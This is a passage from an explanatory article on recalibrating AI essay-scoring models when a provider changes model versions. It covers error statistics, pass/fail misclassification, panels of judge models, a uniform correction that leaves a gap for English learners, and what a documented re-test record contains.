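| Method | Error, average of twelve models | Wrongful fails, Nova Lite | Wrongful passes, Nova Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
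| None | 191 points | 56% | 1% |
| Mean offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile | 178 | 14% | 14% |

*Fails and passes are shares of all essays, at a cutscore of 600 out of 1,000.*

Most of the benefit came from the first 10 anchors. The offset reduced the error to 167 points with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. More anchors can't help much because an offset removes only the average error. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had an error of 243 points and a severity of −189. Removing all of the severity would still leave an error of $\sqrt{243^2-189^2}$, or 153 points.

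These are large errors. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human score would produce an error of about 180. Without recalibration, the models did worse than that on average.

The equipercentile rule probably did poorly because it reproduces the full spread of the human scores, which is a simpler explanation than the overfitting Sunkavalli blames. If $r$ is the correlation between model and human scores, a rule that reproduces the full spread has an error of $\sigma_h\sqrt{2(1-r)}$, while the smallest error a straight line can achieve is $\sigma_h\sqrt{1-r^2}$. With the models' average correlation of about 0.515, these come to 177 and 154 points, almost exactly the equipercentile and linear results, so Sunkavalli's linear rule was probably close to a regression line.

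The recalibration method with the smallest error isn't always the best one. A regression line would shrink the standard deviation of the scores from 180 to about 93 points. If the scores follow a bell curve and human markers award a distinction to the top 7% of students, only about 0.2% would earn one from the recalibrated rater. The equipercentile rule avoids this shrinkage. It also produced as many wrongful fails as wrongful passes, so the pass rate matched the one from the human scores, while the offset raised the pass rate by 6 percentage points.

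No method made Nova Lite accurate enough to use at the cutscore, and even with the offset it put 26% of essays on the wrong side. Some of these misclassifications may come from errors in the human scores, whose reliability is unknown, but the English essays suggest that the models caused many of them. Sunkavalli used the second marker's scores as the standard for one English exam question. By that standard, the first marker wrongly failed 4% of all essays, and the median uncorrected model wrongly failed 66%. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the models should make pass/fail decisions alone, even after recalibration.

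Recalibration worked much better for removing a shift between versions. With 100 anchors, it reduced the average drop of 133 points between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to 0.1, and the correction would be within 13 points of the right value 95% of the time. The difference between two versions' scores varies less from essay to essay than the difference between a model's score and a human's, so the same number of anchors gives a more precise estimate of the shift. However, using the old version as the target carries over any unfairness in its scores.

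### When the ranking has changed

Zhang and Yang converted scores in the other direction, from the old version's scale to the new one's, so that old results could be compared with new ones. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, an isotonic rule fitted to the anchors reduced pass/fail disagreement on the 220 other proposals from 33% to 19%, or from 72 proposals to 42. They calculated this after their planned tests. In the planned test, recalibration made no difference to how closely the old version's top 30% matched the new version's, because an increasing rule doesn't change the order of the proposals.

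The open-weight models give a less encouraging picture. Zhang and Yang fitted each rule on 40 anchors and tested it on the remaining proposals.

| Rule | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| Mean offset | 0.87 | 1.20 |
| Linear | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| Isotonic | 0.85 | 1.37 |
| Equipercentile | 0.87 | 1.33 |

*Average error, in points, when predicting the new version's score.*

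For Gemma, every rule was worse than doing nothing. For Qwen, the linear rule helped slightly and the others made things worse, even though Qwen's change was mostly a uniform shift. These results were partly due to the choice of anchors. A linear rule that Zhang and Yang fitted on 40 randomly chosen ordinary proposals, instead of the 24 anchors, typically removed about three quarters of Qwen's average shift. For Gemma, even 80 random proposals were usually not enough to remove two thirds of the average shift.

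A conversion rule based only on the old score must convert equal scores to the same number. Suppose the old version gave two essays 70 points each, and the new version gives them 75 and 60 because it puts more weight on evidence. The best compromise is to convert both 70s to 67.5, which is wrong by 7.5 points for each essay. Such a rule also can't correct pairs that the new version reversed, like the invented job candidates, without putting other pairs in the wrong order.

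Reproducing the new version's ranking therefore takes more information about each essay. If the team saved the old version's scores for each criterion, it could try to predict the new total from them. Otherwise it has to rescore the essays, though rescoring some of them can be enough. In a simulation with Qwen, the top 30% of proposals by old scores overlapped by 78% with the list that full rescoring would produce. Recalibrating the old scores and mixing in the anchors' new scores raised the overlap to 83%, and rescoring 80 to 150 proposals raised it to 90–94%.

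Recalibration can look excellent when the new version barely distinguishes between proposals. Mistral's new version gave nearly every proposal the same score, and the equipercentile rule reduced the error from 0.63 to 0.06 points by converting nearly every old score to that value.

### Rescoring and human review

Rescoring costs little to run, but it can change people's results. An employer that hasn't yet chosen anyone should rescore the whole pool so that all applicants are ranked by the same version. A school that has already issued results has to decide whether to apply new scores that are lower. If it applies only the increases, it protects students who relied on their results, but the old cohort's average will be higher than if every new score counted.

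Contested scores have created a lot of work in Texas. The state uses an automated engine, which is not a generative model, to score written answers in its STAAR school exams. Schools filed 64,489 rescoring requests in spring 2026, up from 21,620 a year earlier, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Texas Tribune. Human rescoring raised more than 13,300 reading scores, of which 58% had originally come from computers and 42% from humans. This doesn't show that the engine was less accurate than the humans, because schools chose which answers to contest and the engine had done most of the initial grading, as Menchaca reports in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (2026). The corrections also raised the official ratings of 11 districts, according to Menchaca's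 *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (2026).

Humans can instead check scores before anyone receives them. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) found that language models scored Estonian exam essays about as accurately as human markers, but still recommends leaving final decisions to people.

The number of essays that need human review depends on the error that remains after recalibration. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, an essay has less than a 5% chance of being on the wrong side of the cutscore when its score is more than $1.645\,s$ away. With an error of 30 points, humans would check essays within 49 points of the cutscore. With the 154 points that remained on the Portuguese exam, they would check those within 253 points. If the cutscore is near the average, that is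 almost every essay, so the rater would save almost no work.

### Why repeated scoring and panels do not replace validation

Averaging several runs cannot replace human scores, because it does not remove errors that the rater makes every time. When Yang and colleagues took a majority vote of the smallest Qwen3 model's answers on their deliberately tricky set, accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, all below the 50% expected from guessing.

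High consistency can even result from bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had models choose the better of two answers, then swapped their order. Qwen 3 8B had a repeat reliability of 0.992 out of 1, the highest in the study, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time.

Panels of different models have a similar weakness because the models tend to make the same mistakes. If $n$ models' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel contains about as much information as

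$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.56 between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, so those three models were worth about 1.4. The panel's majority was right 93% of the time on one set of paired answers, slightly above the members' average of 92%. On a second set it was right 68% of the time, below their average of 71%. Using different companies' models did not solve the problem. On the first set, the errors of three Gemini models were less correlated than theirs, at 0.42.

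Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models when judging whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The best single model did about as well as the panel on one set of sentences and better on two others. But Kohli needed human labels to identify that model, so this result doesn't justify replacing a panel with a single model.

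A panel that averages its members' essay scores is as strict as its average member. A panel of all twelve of Sunkavalli's models would score Portuguese essays 88 points too low. Panels also need more re-tests, because each member has its own retirement date.

### A uniform correction that leaves a gap

Suppose 10,000 students take an exam and 15% of them are English learners. The old version was neither strict nor lenient with either group. The new version scores English learners 150 points lower than the old one did and everyone else 130 points lower. The average shift is

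$$0.15\times(-150)+0.85\times(-130) = -133.$$

Adding 133 points to every score restores the average, but English learners' scores are then 17 points too low and other students' scores are 3 points too high. This 20-point gap did not exist before the upgrade.

The overall pass rate can stay the same even when this happens. If both groups' scores have a standard deviation of 180 points and the cutscore is at each group's average, about 56 English learners who would have passed under the old version would fail, and about 56 other students who would have failed would pass.

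The usual limit of 0.10 standard deviations equals 18 points, so the English learners' remaining shift of 17 points is just inside it and the gap of 20 points is just outside. The criteria need to state in advance which of the two figures the limit applies to.

| Option | Effect on the gap | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Add 133 points to every score | Leaves 20 points | The school knows which students will lose |
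| Use one rule that varies with the score | Closes it if a stretched scale caused it | Cannot close a gap between essays of equal quality |
| Add 150 for English learners and 130 for others | Closes the average gap | Identical essays get different scores |
| Change the prompt | Unknown until tested | Creates a new rater, which needs its own re-test |
| Keep the old version | Avoids it | Works only until the provider retires that version |
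| Have humans mark all essays near the cutscore | Removes the rater's gap from those decisions | Leaves it in all other scores |
| Withdraw the rater | Removes the rater's gap from every score | Takes about 830 hours, and markers may have biases of their own |

The team should first check whether the gap persists among essays with the same human score. If English learners' essays average 100 points lower in human scores, for example, and the new version takes off an extra 0.2 points for each point of that difference, the stretched scale alone would add 20 points to the gap. Applying the same linear correction to every essay would remove those 20 points.

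If the gap persists, separate corrections are the most direct remedy but the hardest to defend. They require an accurate record of every student's status, and a student would lose 20 points as soon as the school reclassified them as fluent. The correction is also an average, so it adds too many points for English learners whose essays the new version had scored fairly. US law prohibits adjusting employment test scores by race, sex or national origin, and adjusting them by first language could count as adjusting by national origin.

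Changing the prompt is more promising if the team can find the criterion responsible. For example, the new version may let grammar mistakes lower the score for ideas. Scoring each criterion in a separate request might help. In Sunkavalli's test with six inexpensive models, this cut the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16. But it also multiplies the number of requests, and nobody has shown that it narrows gaps between groups.

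For this exam, the school should probably keep the old version for the current session and use the time to test a new prompt. If the old version becomes unavailable first, humans should mark every essay near the cutscore, whoever wrote it. The school should then withhold the exact scores of the remaining essays or label them as provisional, because those scores still contain the gap.

### The re-test record

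A written record lets someone who wasn't involved check the decision. It should include the exact versions, prompt and settings, as well as how many replies the parser could read and what it did with the rest. Yang and colleagues include those parser details in their minimal audit trail, along with corrections for multiple tests. Whoever signs the record should have the authority to stop the rater and should not have built it. The record for the invented exam might look like this.

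| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| What the team tested | Old and new snapshots, with the same prompt, rubric, parser and settings; three runs each |
| On whom | 500 essays from last year's exam, 250 by English learners; results weighted to 15% and 85% |
| Human scores | Two independent markers, who did not see names or model scores |
| Criteria, set before the test | After recalibration: QWK no more than 0.05 lower; gap between groups below 18 points, including its 95% interval |
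| Missing scores | Old version 0; new version 1, which humans marked |
| Overall results | Shift −133 points (−142 to −124); change in QWK after recalibration −0.01 (90% interval −0.04 to +0.02) |
| Results by group | English learners −150 points (−160 to −140); others −130 (−140 to −120); gap 20 (6 to 34) |
| Not tested | Other first languages separately; students with disabilities |
| Decision | QWK criterion met, group criterion not met. Keep the old version for the summer session; revise the prompt and re-test on reserved essays |
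| Signed by | Head of assessment, with the date |
| Lapses | 31 August 2027, or earlier if the provider retires the old version, a canary raises an alarm, or anyone changes the prompt, settings, parser or exam |
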